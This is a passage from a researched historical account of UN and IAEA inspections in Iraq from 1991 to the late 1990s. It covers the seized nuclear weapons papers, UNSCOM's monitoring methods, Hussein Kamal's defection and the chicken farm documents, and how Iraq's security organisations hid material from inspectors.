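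Iraq began to look for a way out of the standoff almost at once. On 24 September it sent the Council several complaints, but in the same round of letters it agreed to let inspectors use helicopters, which it had blocked three weeks earlier. On 25 September it proposed that the inspectors list the documents and photographs before taking them away. The Council had accepted by 27 September, and early on the 28th the inspectors drove back to their hotel with everything they had collected. They visited four more places in Baghdad on the 29th. According to press reports summarised by CNS, they finished the inventory the same day and flew out 5,000 pages of records, 3,000 photographs and 19 hours of videotape. Iraq dated the inventory to 30 September.

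Both sides gained from the list. The inspectors kept the originals, which they had held out for. Iraq got a record of what had left the country, which gave it some protection against forged additions. Iraq also learned exactly how much the inspectors knew, which was probably more useful. Kay observed in another context that when the Iraqis thought the inspectors knew about part of a purchase, they admitted only that part. With the list, they could fit their next admissions to the evidence the inspectors held.

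### What the documents proved

The most important paper was a progress report on the main parts of a weapon design. According to Thorne, it covered an initiator made of polonium and beryllium, theoretical calculations on the hydrodynamics of a simple implosion system, and early work on detonation and firing.

In an implosion weapon, explosives surround a core of uranium or plutonium that is too small to sustain a chain reaction at its normal density. They squeeze it from all sides at once. Neutrons are then more likely to hit another nucleus before they escape, and the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain the reaction, falls with the square of the density:

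$$M_c \propto \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If the explosives double the density, a quarter of the material is enough. The hydrodynamic calculations describe how the metal flows under that pressure, and the firing system has to set off the charges almost simultaneously to compress the metal evenly. The initiator at the centre supplies the neutrons to start the reaction by mixing polonium and beryllium at the right instant, so that particles from the polonium knock neutrons out of the beryllium.

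Implosion suited Iraq because it needs less uranium than the simpler method used in the Hiroshima bomb, which fired one piece of uranium into another and took about 64 kilograms. The IAEA's figures imply that the planned separators at Tarmiya would have produced under 20 kilograms a year, so Iraq would have waited more than three years for a bomb of that type.

An initiator of this kind is also much harder than a calutron to explain as civil research. Zifferero said on 27 September, while the papers were still in the car park, that they were certainly evidence of a weapons programme. Leonard Spector, a proliferation specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called them "the ultimate smoking gun", though it was unclear how far Iraq had used the design information. The inspectors also learned from organisation charts and payrolls that the programme was large, well organised and well funded, and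 which people to question.

The IAEA sent the Security Council its first report on the inspection on 8 October, and a seventh team, which included weapons experts, arrived three days later. In a letter of 14 October, Iraq acknowledged that it had researched nuclear weapons. The IAEA attached the letter to its report on the seventh inspection and noted that it confirmed the documents found in September were valid. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had done calculations and experiments on a basic weapon but did not yet have a working design. Studies of the detonators, the implosion and the explosive lenses, which shape the blast so that it converges on the core, were not far advanced.

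The seventh team also established the purpose of al-Atheer, the plant that had received the concealment orders in April. Iraq had declared it as a materials research centre. The Iraqis had made it look unfinished, so during the war American planners did not think the main building worth bombing and hit the cafeteria and some stores instead. IAEA inspectors had visited in the summer but could not determine its purpose. In October they returned repeatedly to suspected sites and concluded that al-Atheer was the weapons programme's main plant and test site. On 21 October, the last day of the inspection, Iraq admitted that it had built al-Atheer partly to serve that programme.

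Iraqi officials worded the admission carefully. According to the IAEA, they said that the plant would meet the needs of weapons work once the political decision had been taken, which implied that nobody had yet taken it. On 12 October the seventh team had given the Iraqis questions, some of which arose from the secret progress reports. Iraq finished answering them during the next inspection, in November, and the IAEA described the answers as vague and general. Iraq conceded little beyond what the documents made undeniable, which is consistent with Kay's observation about purchases. The Iraqis later blew up the plant under the inspectors' direction.

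### Iraq's complaint against Kay

The first of Iraq's two explanations for the papers was that they were personnel records. On 24 September Iraq told the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by copying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, and that this put the lives of the people named in them at risk. In his letter of 2 October the foreign minister also called the collection of names a violation of human rights that served American intelligence.

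This was partly true, since the team did collect personnel files and payrolls. The fear for the scientists' safety also had some basis. According to press reports, the Iraqi government thought that Israeli agents might kill them, and the Special Commission decided not to publish their names. But a payroll is also evidence of who was building a weapon, and Resolution 707 demanded access to records with no exception for personal ones.

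The second explanation was that the papers might be forgeries. The minister wrote that Iraq knew nothing of some of the documents seized on 23 and 24 September, and that the team must have searched the buildings before the staff arrived only to plant papers there. This accusation is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the team was invading the privacy of Iraqi employees. The minister also weakened the forgery claim in the same letter by saying that Iraq would recognise the documents in the inventory of 30 September. Twelve days later Iraq confirmed that the September papers were valid.

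His third charge, that Kay was working for Washington, was harder to dismiss. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1992 that the inspectors had phoned their findings directly to the US State Department during the siege, and that the United Nations later apologised for it. The foreign minister quoted Ekeus as telling journalists on 30 September that Washington had received important information from Kay before the UN did, and that the Commission was unhappy about it. American newspapers also knew a good deal at the time. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, an article written while the team was still in the car park and later reproduced by the Wisconsin Project, cites administration officials as saying that the documents might include a master list of Iraq's foreign suppliers.

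The calls had a practical purpose. If Iraqi officials had taken the second set of papers as they had taken the first, only the information the team had already passed on would have been left. But Kay could have passed it to New York and Vienna instead, and his calls to Washington gave Iraq a fact to support its claim that the inspectors were spies. He denied that anyone on the teams was a spy but conceded that some technicians were on loan from intelligence agencies. He argued that this was unavoidable because people who are good at photographing documents quickly have usually done it professionally.

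The episode ended Kay's work as an inspector. Blix told him that he could not go to Iraq again. Kay left the agency early in 1992, partly because Iraq's claim that he was a CIA agent made a return to Baghdad impossible.

### Why the papers were still there

Iraq had known the team was coming. Kay told Frontline that one of the documents the inspectors took was an order sent about two weeks before they arrived. The order named him as the team's leader, predicted that he would be looking for documents, and told the building's chief of security to remove everything sensitive. The chief had written at the bottom that he could not do it in the time available.

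Kay did not explain how Iraq had found out. The Iraqis may have learned his name from the ordinary notification, since the inspectorates had to tell Iraq who was leading each team, and after his first two missions they could easily have guessed what he wanted. They had far more warning than the few minutes they had at Falluja in June, yet they failed to clear a building full of paper, which is much easier to destroy than a 40-ton magnet.

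The 5,000 pages that left Baghdad would have weighed about 25 kilograms, assuming one page to a sheet. One man could have carried them out in two suitcases if he had known which ones to take. The security chief's problem was that they were scattered through a working office among many more harmless papers. If the building held half a million pages and each took ten seconds to judge, sorting them would have taken about 1,400 hours, or more than three weeks for eight people working eight-hour days. Extra staff would have helped only if they understood the programme well enough to judge the papers, and secrecy limits how many people can be trusted with that knowledge.

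He could also have put all of it on one lorry, sorted or not, since half a million pages weigh about two and a half tons. Nobody recorded why he did not, but the most likely reason is that people were still using the papers. Unlike digital files, the drawings, test results and staff lists existed on paper in few copies, and engineers who lost them would have to do the work again. Iraq meant to keep the programme's knowledge, so burning everything was unattractive, and sending it away would have stopped the office and left the records somewhere less well guarded. Gathering the documents in central Baghdad had presumably made them easier to protect, but it also meant that a single defector could point the inspectors to a large part of them.

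Events on the second day also suggest that paper takes time to remove. After the raid of 23 September, Iraq knew what the inspectors were looking for and that they were searching central Baghdad. It had a night to empty the other building, yet the inspectors still found many papers there the next morning, though officials may have assumed that seizing the first set had ended the matter.

Documents were also a good target because the inspectors could use them immediately. Identifying the magnets had taken specialists, but anyone who knew Arabic and some weapons physics could understand a progress report on a bomb. The team could photograph a page or read it out before an official could object. After that, Iraq could no longer suppress the information by seizing the original, though the original was still better evidence in a dispute over forgery.

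The early entry mattered despite the two weeks' warning. Two weeks was too short to sort the files and remove every sensitive paper, but removing the worst one would have taken minutes. If staff had been at their desks when the inspectors reached the gate, someone might well have taken the progress report out the back. The team arrived two hours before anyone expected it, so nobody who knew which papers were dangerous was there to remove them.

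The inspectors were also lucky to have the defector, and lucky in the security chief's failure, which Thorne calls a lapse and for which Kay thanked God. If the Iraqis had had another fortnight, or a more ruthless official, the inspectors might have found an empty office. But a hurried clearance tends to leave something behind. After the invasion of 2003, Kay led the American search for Iraq's weapons. His testimony, reposted by American Rhetoric, describes a nuclear design centre in Baghdad where his searchers found deliberately destroyed documents next to untouched ones. Looters had also been through the building, so it is hard to know what the people destroying the papers had intended.

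Iraq still had many other records. The inspectors did not see most of them until August 1995, when Iraq led them to a far larger collection on a farm.

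## 1992 to 1995: incomplete declarations and the defection that exposed them

On 5 July 1992, chemical weapons inspectors under Major Karen Jansen of the US Army asked to search a building at the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad. UNSCOM said it had reliable information about an archive there, which it suspected dealt with Iraq's missile programme. Iraq refused entry and called the request "provocative and designed to humiliate the Iraqi government", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors in Standoff at Iraq Ministry*. Headquarters told Jansen to keep watch during negotiations, so the inspectors parked their jeeps outside and waited.

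Jansen's team could only watch the doors, whereas Kay's team in September 1991 had already entered and obtained the papers when Iraq surrounded it. Thousands of demonstrators gathered to shout insults, and Jansen left Iraq with four of her group while twelve inspectors stayed. The Independent's *Iraqi attack leads to UN pull-back* reports that a man then attacked the inspectors with a skewer while Iraqi guards stood by. UNSCOM withdrew them after 18 days. *Iraq defiant as America warns of war* (Cockburn and Castle, 1992) reports that a few days later Saddam Hussein's press spokesman called the inspectors CIA spies and urged Iraqis to taunt and humiliate them.

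The United States threatened force. The Security Council did not, but it strengthened its description of Iraq's conduct from "material breach" to "material and unacceptable breach". Ekeus eventually negotiated a search on condition that no American, British or French inspector took part. The Arms Control Association records that some people thought this set a bad precedent by letting Iraq influence who inspected it.

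The new team went in on 28 July, 23 days after the first request and about six days after the watch outside had ended. It found nothing directly related to banned weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992) reported that the team's German leader, Achim Biermann, said Iraq could have removed relevant material. The Iraqi press claimed a victory, and President Bush said that Saddam Hussein had "caved in".

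The search told UNSCOM almost nothing about whether the archive had existed. Let $A$ be the possibility that it was in the building on 5 July, and $E$ an empty search. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the search:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

If there was never an archive, the search was bound to find nothing, so the denominator of the first fraction is 1. Suppose the inspectors were 80% sure of their information, or odds of 4 to 1, and that a search on the first day would have missed a real archive three times in ten. An empty building on 5 July would have cut the odds to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. After three weeks Iraq would almost certainly have moved the papers, so a search would have missed a real archive perhaps 95 times in a hundred. The odds would have fallen only to 3.8 to 1, and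 the inspectors should still have been about 79% sure.

The refusal was also weak evidence of an archive. A government with one to protect would have kept the inspectors out, but a government with nothing to hide might have done the same because it objected to foreigners searching its ministries or saw a chance to embarrass the United Nations. Although the inspectors watched the doors for 18 days, they could not stop anyone from burning paper indoors or carrying it out in a briefcase.

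### Declarations that followed the evidence

In May and June 1992 Iraq also gave UNSCOM what it called full, final and complete disclosures of its weapons programmes. UNSCOM later found all of them incomplete. Iraq conceded only what the inspectors seemed to know, as Kay had found with its purchases, and described each new account as complete. Tucker calls this pattern "cheat and retreat". The declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments.

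UNSCOM could sometimes learn from what Iraq left out. Iraq declared that only ten people had worked on biological weapons, all on defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that the list had senior officials and technical staff but nobody in between, and deduced that Iraq was hiding the managers. It eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

Inspectors found it harder to judge al-Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that Iraq said was for animal feed and pesticide. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* describes how inspectors took samples there in September 1991, which a laboratory reported as negative, and returned in each of the next three years. They noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and an implausible business case, and suspected that Iraq had meant the plant for a later stage of its weapons programme.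 But al-Hakam had few of the safety barriers their own countries would have required for work with dangerous microbes, so the inspectors thought it unsuitable for producing them. Iraq had accepted a higher risk, and later admitted that in 1990 the plant had made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax.

UNMOVIC concluded that negative samples can easily mislead inspectors and help the inspected side argue its case. It also criticised the sampling because the samples came from only a few pieces of equipment and went to one laboratory. Iraq had cleaned the plant before anyone arrived. As at the ministry, a negative result would have been much stronger evidence if Iraq had not had time to prepare.

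### Cameras, tags and daily visits

Routine monitoring began in earnest after Iraq accepted Resolution 715 in November 1993. In 1994 visiting experts surveyed 33 missile-related facilities and decided what to monitor at each. That August a resident missile team moved into the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, in the former Canal Hotel. Other teams covered chemical and biological sites, including breweries and dairies whose equipment could also grow bacteria.

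Iraq was still allowed to build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so the inspectors couldn't simply look for missile factories. UNSCOM explained its method in a January 1999 review, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). It chose about 50 "check points", stages of production that a critical part had to pass through. One was the flow-forming machine, which shapes sections of a rocket engine's combustion chamber. By counting the parts that came off the machine, inspectors could estimate how many missiles Iraq could assemble and notice if parts went missing. By late 1998 there were 74 cameras at 15 missile sites, most of them trained on check points. Staff at the centre could watch the pictures remotely, and in 1995 they collected the tapes at least every 30 days.

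This method works only if the parts can't be made on another machine elsewhere. UNSCOM accepted that similar, untagged equipment probably existed in Iraq, so it also sent teams to sites that Iraq had not declared.

Inspectors put tamper-proof tags on important equipment and on the permitted missiles that Iraq might modify to fly further. Up to three times a year they chose as many as a tenth of the tagged missiles and asked Iraq to present them. Iraq got the list ten days ahead and decided where to show them. If Iraq had altered $k$ missiles and each round drew a fresh random tenth, the chance of picking at least one altered missile within a year would be roughly

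$$1 - 0.9^{3k}$$

The chance that the sample includes at least one converted missile is 27% if Iraq converted one, 79% if it converted five and 96% if it converted ten. A small sample could therefore deter a conversion large enough to matter militarily. Ten days' notice did less harm here than it would in a search for hidden papers, provided that Iraq couldn't repair or replace a broken tag.

The resident missile team, which UNSCOM aimed to staff with five to seven technical inspectors, made about 350 inspections a year, most of them without notice. The inspectors watched the work, checked it against Iraq's declarations, confirmed that tagged machines were in place and might question the staff. They did not regularly search documents or computers, hold formal interviews or take samples. Their visits might therefore catch a machine making a prohibited part, but would miss prohibited designs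 kept in files.

UNSCOM had chosen the least intrusive system that it thought would work. It assumed that Iraq would cooperate, that the old weapons would all be accounted for, and that early discrepancies would be honest mistakes. The missile monitors therefore had no instructions to look for hidden missiles, which was the job of separate teams. Iraq had declared most of the sites they visited. UNSCOM's experts were usually on loan from governments for three to six months, so they had little time to learn how Iraq's programmes worked. UNSCOM also came to believe that Iraq was tracking its teams well enough to predict the time and place of some inspections.

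Monitoring did catch Iraq breaking the rules at sites under watch. In April 1995 UNSCOM ordered Iraq to stop using and destroy five machines it had bought for banned rocket engines. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of 11 October 1995 records that the factory staff kept the machines running to make parts for current missiles. UNSCOM found out mainly from its cameras, and Iraq destroyed the machines by the end of July. That June and July, chemical inspectors also discovered that Iraq had moved and used four major pieces of tagged equipment without permission, and they made Iraq put them back.

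### What the monitors missed

Iraq did some of its secret missile work with staff and at sites that UNSCOM was monitoring. According to UNSCOM's 1998 briefing, posted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraqi engineers tried in 1993 and 1994 to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud-type missiles, using gyroscopes that Iraq had kept back. A gyroscope tracks which way a missile is pointing, and a long-range missile needs good ones to land near its target. Iraq later admitted that it had ordered one of its missile facilities to start work on banned gyroscope instruments in late 1993, about when it accepted the monitoring plan.

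In another project, Iraq converted anti-aircraft missiles for use against ground targets and flight-tested them in secret. UNSCOM judged that these could exceed the permitted range. Iraq disclosed the project only in 1995. UNSCOM's briefing dates it to 1993 and 1994, but its 1999 review implies that Iraq claimed to have stopped by 1993.

The missile Iraq had converted was the Soviet-designed SA-2, which UNSCOM had decided in 1994 not to tag. UNSCOM knew of the risk because Iraq had tried to convert SA-2s before the war, but it wanted to respect Iraqi concerns about air defence. UNSCOM began tagging them in 1996, after Iraq had admitted the conversions.

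The resident team began work only in August 1994, so some of these activities took place before the full system existed. UNMOVIC also makes a fair case that monitoring restrained Iraq. It found that Iraq never formally accepted the inspectors' technical limits on its missiles, but produced none that exceeded them while inspectors were there. Iraq resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, after the inspectors had left. The monitors seem to have been much better at limiting what Iraq built than at detecting what it was learning to build.

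### Nearly closing the files

By the spring of 1995 UNSCOM thought two of its three files were nearly finished. Its inspectors had supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical warfare agents and over 28,000 chemical munitions. At the end of May, Tariq Aziz told Ekeus that Iraq would settle the biological question in late June if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile files closed, the IAEA closed the nuclear one, and Iraq then thought the sanctions were likely to end.

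Ekeus did not declare the missile and chemical files closed, but UNSCOM's report of 20 June, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), came close. UNSCOM was confident that Iraq "does not now have any significant proscribed capability" in either field. It acknowledged that nobody could verify every item, because of Iraq's wars and its secret destruction of weapons, but it found no pattern in the remaining gaps that suggested concealment. It said it could check the rest while monitoring went on. In its 1998 briefing, UNSCOM described the understanding with Aziz as an "implicit deal" and said it had been in a position to consider moving both files to monitoring.

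Iraq responded on 1 July by admitting for the first time that it had run an offensive biological programme and made two agents at al-Hakam, but it denied ever putting them into weapons. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors who had traced Iraq's unexplained imports of growth medium. Aziz's bargain probably also affected the timing.

On 17 July Saddam Hussein threatened to end cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister soon set a deadline of 31 August. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekeus a formal biological declaration, which it again called full, final and complete, but which still denied any weapons.

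### Hussein Kamal's flight

General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Jordan the next day. *Turmoil in Iraq* (Baram, 1995) lists his posts as minister of industry and head of the military industries. He had run the banned weapons programmes for long periods, so he could tell the inspectors much of what Iraq had kept from them.

On 13 August General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, invited Ekeus back to Baghdad. He wrote that Kamal himself had hidden the information and had ordered the technical staff not to tell Aziz or Rashid. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline. On 17 August, less than two weeks after its latest full, final and complete declaration, Iraq told Ekeus to disregard that declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the 1991 war.

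Over the next two days Iraq also admitted that it had built and tested its own Scud-type engines. This undermined UNSCOM's attempt to account for the 819 missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, because the total might be higher if Iraq could build its own, and UNSCOM had no reliable figure for how many engines it had made. In 1992 Iraq had claimed to have secretly destroyed 89 missiles, but the true figure was 83. Iraq seems to have added the other six to hide missiles used in undeclared tests and its efforts to make its own.

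### The chicken farm

On 20 August, before leaving Baghdad, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had told him a great deal without handing over a single document to support it. Shortly afterwards Rashid asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at the Haidar farm, which he said belonged to Kamal. Ekeus's team found some 150 crates in a locked chicken house there. The crates held papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes, photographs and banned missile parts. UNSCOM counted well over half a million pages, most of them on the nuclear programme.

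Iraq had said for years that it had destroyed all such records in 1991. It now admitted that in the summer of that year a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents. The directors understood this to mean papers on production technology. Security officers collected the boxes and, by Iraq's account, gave no receipts.

UNSCOM soon doubted that it had received everything. The farm's manager told interviewers that SSO officers had seized the farm about ten days before Ekeus arrived, which would be two or three days after Kamal reached Jordan. UNSCOM then found from aerial photographs that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before the handover. Iraq never gave a credible explanation.

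The papers also had gaps. They included nothing from the defence ministry or the headquarters of the military industries, and UNSCOM thought that more records must exist on production, foreign suppliers and purchasing. Ministry papers may never have been at the farm, since the 1991 order went to the directors of individual sites. But UNSCOM's 1999 report says that the collection also had no documents showing which production techniques Iraq had mastered. This is better evidence that someone had sorted the collection, because the directors believed they had been told to save those documents.

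Ten days would have been enough to screen the papers. At ten seconds a page, 18 people working eight hours a day could have checked half a million pages, and a smaller group could have removed whole boxes by their labels. They might also have missed things, and the papers did incriminate Iraq. In March 1995 it had declared that it made the nerve agent VX only on a laboratory scale, between 1987 and 1988. When inspectors produced evidence from the farm, Iraq admitted a much larger effort. UNSCOM concluded that the work had run from at least May 1985 to December 1990 and had reached industrial scale. The documents also revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for the chemical weapons programme.

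### What Kamal told the inspectors

Two days after the farm visit, Ekeus, Zifferero and the UNSCOM inspector Nikita Smidovich met Kamal in Amman for about three hours, with an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. In UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Smidovich recorded Kamal as saying, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." Kamal said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, and that Iraq had destroyed the biological ones after inspections began.

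He also said that Iraq had kept the means to start again, including blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and microfiches of its nuclear work. He said that the "Special Guards" were hiding two Scud launchers in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme, and that employees of the military industries had taken documents home. He predicted "a new war of searches". When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamal answered that it was the first step towards resuming production. He said it was a "joke" to claim that the documents had been hidden at his farm, or that he had been the one withholding information.

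Kamal had his own reasons for shifting blame, and his memory was imperfect. He did not recall Iraq resuming chemical weapons production before the 1991 war, except perhaps in a minimal amount, but Iraq later declared that it had made 1.5 tonnes of VX in 1990. He was probably also untruthful about his contacts. Fischer noted in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview for Time magazine, that Kamal denied meeting the CIA although authoritative sources said he had. However, a defector who wanted foreign help against Saddam Hussein had a strong motive to say that the weapons still existed. Kamal said they did not, which makes his statement more credible, and American investigators reached much the same conclusion after 2003.

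UNSCOM could not verify Kamal's claim in 1995. He gave few dates or details, and he described the same undocumented destruction that Iraq had already used to hide what it kept. The statement became a public controversy only in 2003, when Newsweek published it. According to Democracy Now!, Newsweek reported that inspectors had kept it quiet to bluff Iraq into disclosing more, and a CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Kamal could not clarify it, because he had returned to Iraq some months after defecting and been killed.

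### The smuggled gyroscopes

Aziz promised after the defection that Iraq would now be completely open. In October 1995 Iraq handed over 18 gyroscope instruments for banned missiles but did not satisfactorily explain why it had kept them. On 16 November it submitted a new missile declaration of more than 2,500 pages and said it would make no substantive changes.

In the same month, it emerged that Jordan had intercepted a large shipment of high-grade missile components bound for Iraq. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 17 December reports that Iraq denied trying to buy them but acknowledged that some were already in the country. UNSCOM later established that in 1995 Iraq had imported gyroscopes that could guide long-range missiles. The November declaration mentioned neither these imports nor the converted anti-aircraft missiles.

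UNSCOM had already learned that autumn that Iraq was buying missile equipment through middlemen and front companies, but the Jordanian authorities, not UNSCOM, stopped the shipment. The monitoring system had no working mechanism for tracking imports at the time. UNSCOM and the IAEA had proposed one to the Security Council's sanctions committee in February 1995, but the Council did not approve it until March 1996. The cameras covered machines in factories, so they could miss gyroscopes that were imported already finished.

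### Why Iraq confessed in August

Kamal's defection probably helped UNSCOM more than his interview did, because most of Iraq's August admissions did not result from what he told the inspectors. On 17 August, five days before they met him, Iraq admitted that it had filled biological weapons. Iraq had usually admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew. Once Kamal was in Amman, it had to assume that they would soon know everything he did, because it did not know how much he would say.

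UNSCOM's earlier work also made the admissions more useful. Its inspectors could recognise a partial answer because they had already traced the growth medium, questioned the staff lists and asked suppliers about VX ingredients. In December 1995 UNSCOM wrote that the new disclosures on biological weapons and VX confirmed what it had long believed. But six months earlier it had told the Security Council that the missile and chemical gaps did not suggest concealment, and by 1999 it had conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years.

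If Kamal had stayed in Baghdad, UNSCOM would probably have kept pressing Iraq about biological weapons, because it already had strong evidence of them. Its missile and chemical investigations might have shrunk to routine follow-up, although Ekeus had insisted on the right to continue them. Monitors regularly visited Iraq's missile factories, but the proof that Iraq had made its own engines was in old test records and known to staff who had been ordered to keep quiet.

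The defection led UNSCOM to stop taking Iraq's account of the secret destruction at face value and to start looking for documents. UNSCOM also concluded that one man could not have hidden so much for four years, and in late 1995 it began to investigate the organisations responsible for the concealment.

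## The organisations and methods Iraq used to hide material

UNSCOM began by working out what jobs four years of hiding material must have involved. Engineers had to choose which parts and papers were worth keeping, agents abroad had to set up front companies and buy whatever was missing, and drivers and guards had to move the material around the country and keep quiet about it. UNSCOM concluded that no single organisation could have done all this, so it looked for several. It explained this conclusion in the annex on obstruction that the United Nations published in January 1999.

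UNSCOM's investigators interviewed Iraqis inside and outside the country, studied papers that inspection teams had found, and used aerial photographs to see which vehicles moved while a team was at work. According to the United Nations report of April 1998, a special unit was by then running its own inspections based on this research.

### The committee, the SSO and the Special Republican Guard

By January 1999 UNSCOM believed that a small committee of senior officials, under Saddam Hussein's presidential secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, made the main decisions about concealment. The committee directed a unit that moved, hid and guarded the material. The Special Security Organization (SSO) played "a key role" in running this unit and in tracking the inspectors. UNSCOM had recently heard this from several sources it did not name, whose accounts differed only in minor details.

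UNSCOM was more cautious about the SSO elsewhere in the annex, where it "assessed" that orders came from a senior body that "appeared to be" the SSO. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British inquiry into the 2003 war, kept both phrases in quotation marks when it summarised the annex.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, later learned more about how these people worked together. The SSO had over 5,500 staff, and its main job was to detect threats to Saddam Hussein. His son Qusay took charge of it in late 1991 or early 1992, aged about 24, and relied on Hussein Kamal, who had run it in the 1980s. Qusay reported to Mahmoud, who opened the SSO's letters himself and chose what the president would see. This put Mahmoud in a good position to chair a committee on concealment, but it does not prove that he did.

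UNSCOM had firmer evidence about the Special Republican Guard, which supplied trucks and officers. Photographs from 1991 showed the Guard's vehicles moving nuclear equipment that Iraq was hiding from the IAEA. Men who had taken part, such as the major with the villa, also described their work. Iraq denied the Guard's role for about 15 months and then admitted it, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997). The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that before 1996 the Guard had specific orders to work with the SSO to hide weapons-related material.

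UNSCOM reasoned that Iraq would buy banned parts as it had in the 1980s, when its General Intelligence Service, the Mukhabarat, handled secret purchases abroad. The gyroscope shipments of 1995 seemed to confirm this. In 1999 UNSCOM called them "direct evidence" of the service's involvement, but in its October 1997 report it had said only that it strongly suspected one person behind the purchase of having links to Iraqi intelligence. When inspectors questioned the head of the service's directorate for clandestine operations in September 1997, he denied any part in banned purchases. But at about the same time, Iraqi officials admitted that the service had helped to buy banned items in secret.

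The Military Industrial Commission, which ran the weapons factories, gave technical advice on the concealment. UNSCOM inferred this because a truck driver could not tell a critical missile part from scrap. Iraq acknowledged the Commission's role.

UNSCOM's model of who ran the concealment had changed over the years. An early Washington Institute summary, from Ekeus's time as chairman, put the Special Republican Guard in overall charge. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had just resigned from UNSCOM, gave a different account in a 1998 talk that the Washington Institute also summarised. He put four security services under the presidential secretariat, including the General Security Directorate, which UNSCOM's final model does not mention. The revisions suggest that UNSCOM knew much more about which organisations did the physical work than about who gave them orders.

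### Learning where the inspectors were going

Iraq's first task in any inspection was to gain more warning time. For *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*, Silverman (2002) interviewed Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993 to 2000, and Richard Spertzel, its biological weapons specialist. Both said that Iraq built detailed profiles of the inspectors and their expertise and followed their travel long before they arrived. A team's expertise could hint at its target, since a team full of microbiologists was unlikely to be heading for a missile plant. One new inspector had moved between Salt Lake City and Minneapolis a few days before flying to Iraq, and Spertzel remembered an Iraqi official asking her how far apart the two cities were.

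In Baghdad the surveillance continued in the hotels. A member of an inspection team in September 1991 kept a diary that mentions listening devices in a dresser lamp and daily room searches by "more than the maid". The US Defense Department later released the diary through GulfLINK, its online archive of Gulf War papers.

Other reports are less reliable. Phillips (2002), in *Disarming Iraq*, claimed that Iraqi agents also bugged the inspectors' offices, tapped their telephones, monitored UN radio frequencies, and spied on UNSCOM in Bahrain and New York. Phillips worked for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He was arguing against relying on new inspections and took most of these claims from other people's accounts. He also repeated a story that Hussein Kamal, at his meeting with UNSCOM in Amman, was shocked to recognise its interpreter as one of his own spies. This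 seems inconsistent with UNSCOM's note of the meeting, which records that the interpreter came from the Jordanian royal court, though the story may be a distorted version of something true.

UNSCOM's own procedures also gave Iraq some warning. Teams flew into Habbaniyah, a long drive from Baghdad, because Iraq refused to let them land at the closer Rasheed airbase. Before an inspection in June 1997, UNSCOM's chairman sent Iraq the names of people the team wanted to question, which would have told Iraq what the team was investigating. Iraq produced only one of the 18 people UNSCOM asked for on that inspection.

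Iraq could predict when some inspections would happen, so UNSCOM warned in its 1999 review against "sanctuaries in time", periods when Iraq could expect no inspections. Iraq could run a secret workshop during those periods without knowing every site the inspectors would visit.

Phillips also cited a panel of former inspectors who thought that only half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had really surprised the Iraqis. The figure is a recollection, and Phillips did not explain how the panel judged what counted as a surprise. An inspection could also succeed without complete surprise. Kay's team found the bomb papers in September 1991 although Iraq had known for two weeks that the team was coming.

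### Delay and removal

The delays often began before the inspectors set out. Teams travelled with Iraqi escorts, and Spertzel recalled mornings when the escorts did not appear and a team due to leave at 7.30 left at 9.30. On the road, other Iraqi vehicles sometimes cut into the inspectors' convoy and split it, risking an accident.

Hospitality could also slow a team. The diary describes an unannounced visit to an air base at Tikrit, where the brigadier in command gave the inspectors tea and a briefing, then had their bus follow his car round the perimeter. Nothing in the diary suggests he was hiding anything, but he had some control over the pace of the visit and what the inspectors saw first.

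Inspectors usually had to wait for a senior official before they could enter buildings that Iraq called sensitive. On 17 September 1997 one team waited 50 minutes outside a site in central Baghdad while it watched and filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping ash into a nearby river. Between 10 and 20 September UNSCOM's teams recorded people removing or destroying papers at three sites. UNSCOM admitted that it could not know what the papers were.

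John Yurechko, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, called this combination of delay and clearance "sanitization" in a briefing described by Rhem (2002), in *Iraqi Denial and Deception Far Beyond Battlefield Tactics*. He said it depended on mobility and good command. Iraq could have had both, because convoys under the SSO could pass checkpoints without papers. The SSO also had a battalion-sized unit, partly in police cars, that guarded strategically important roads around Baghdad and Tikrit. The Iraq Survey Group did not link this unit to hidden weapons and found that it rarely did anything but guard roads. Still, a convoy that the SSO wanted to get through was unlikely to meet trouble on those roads.

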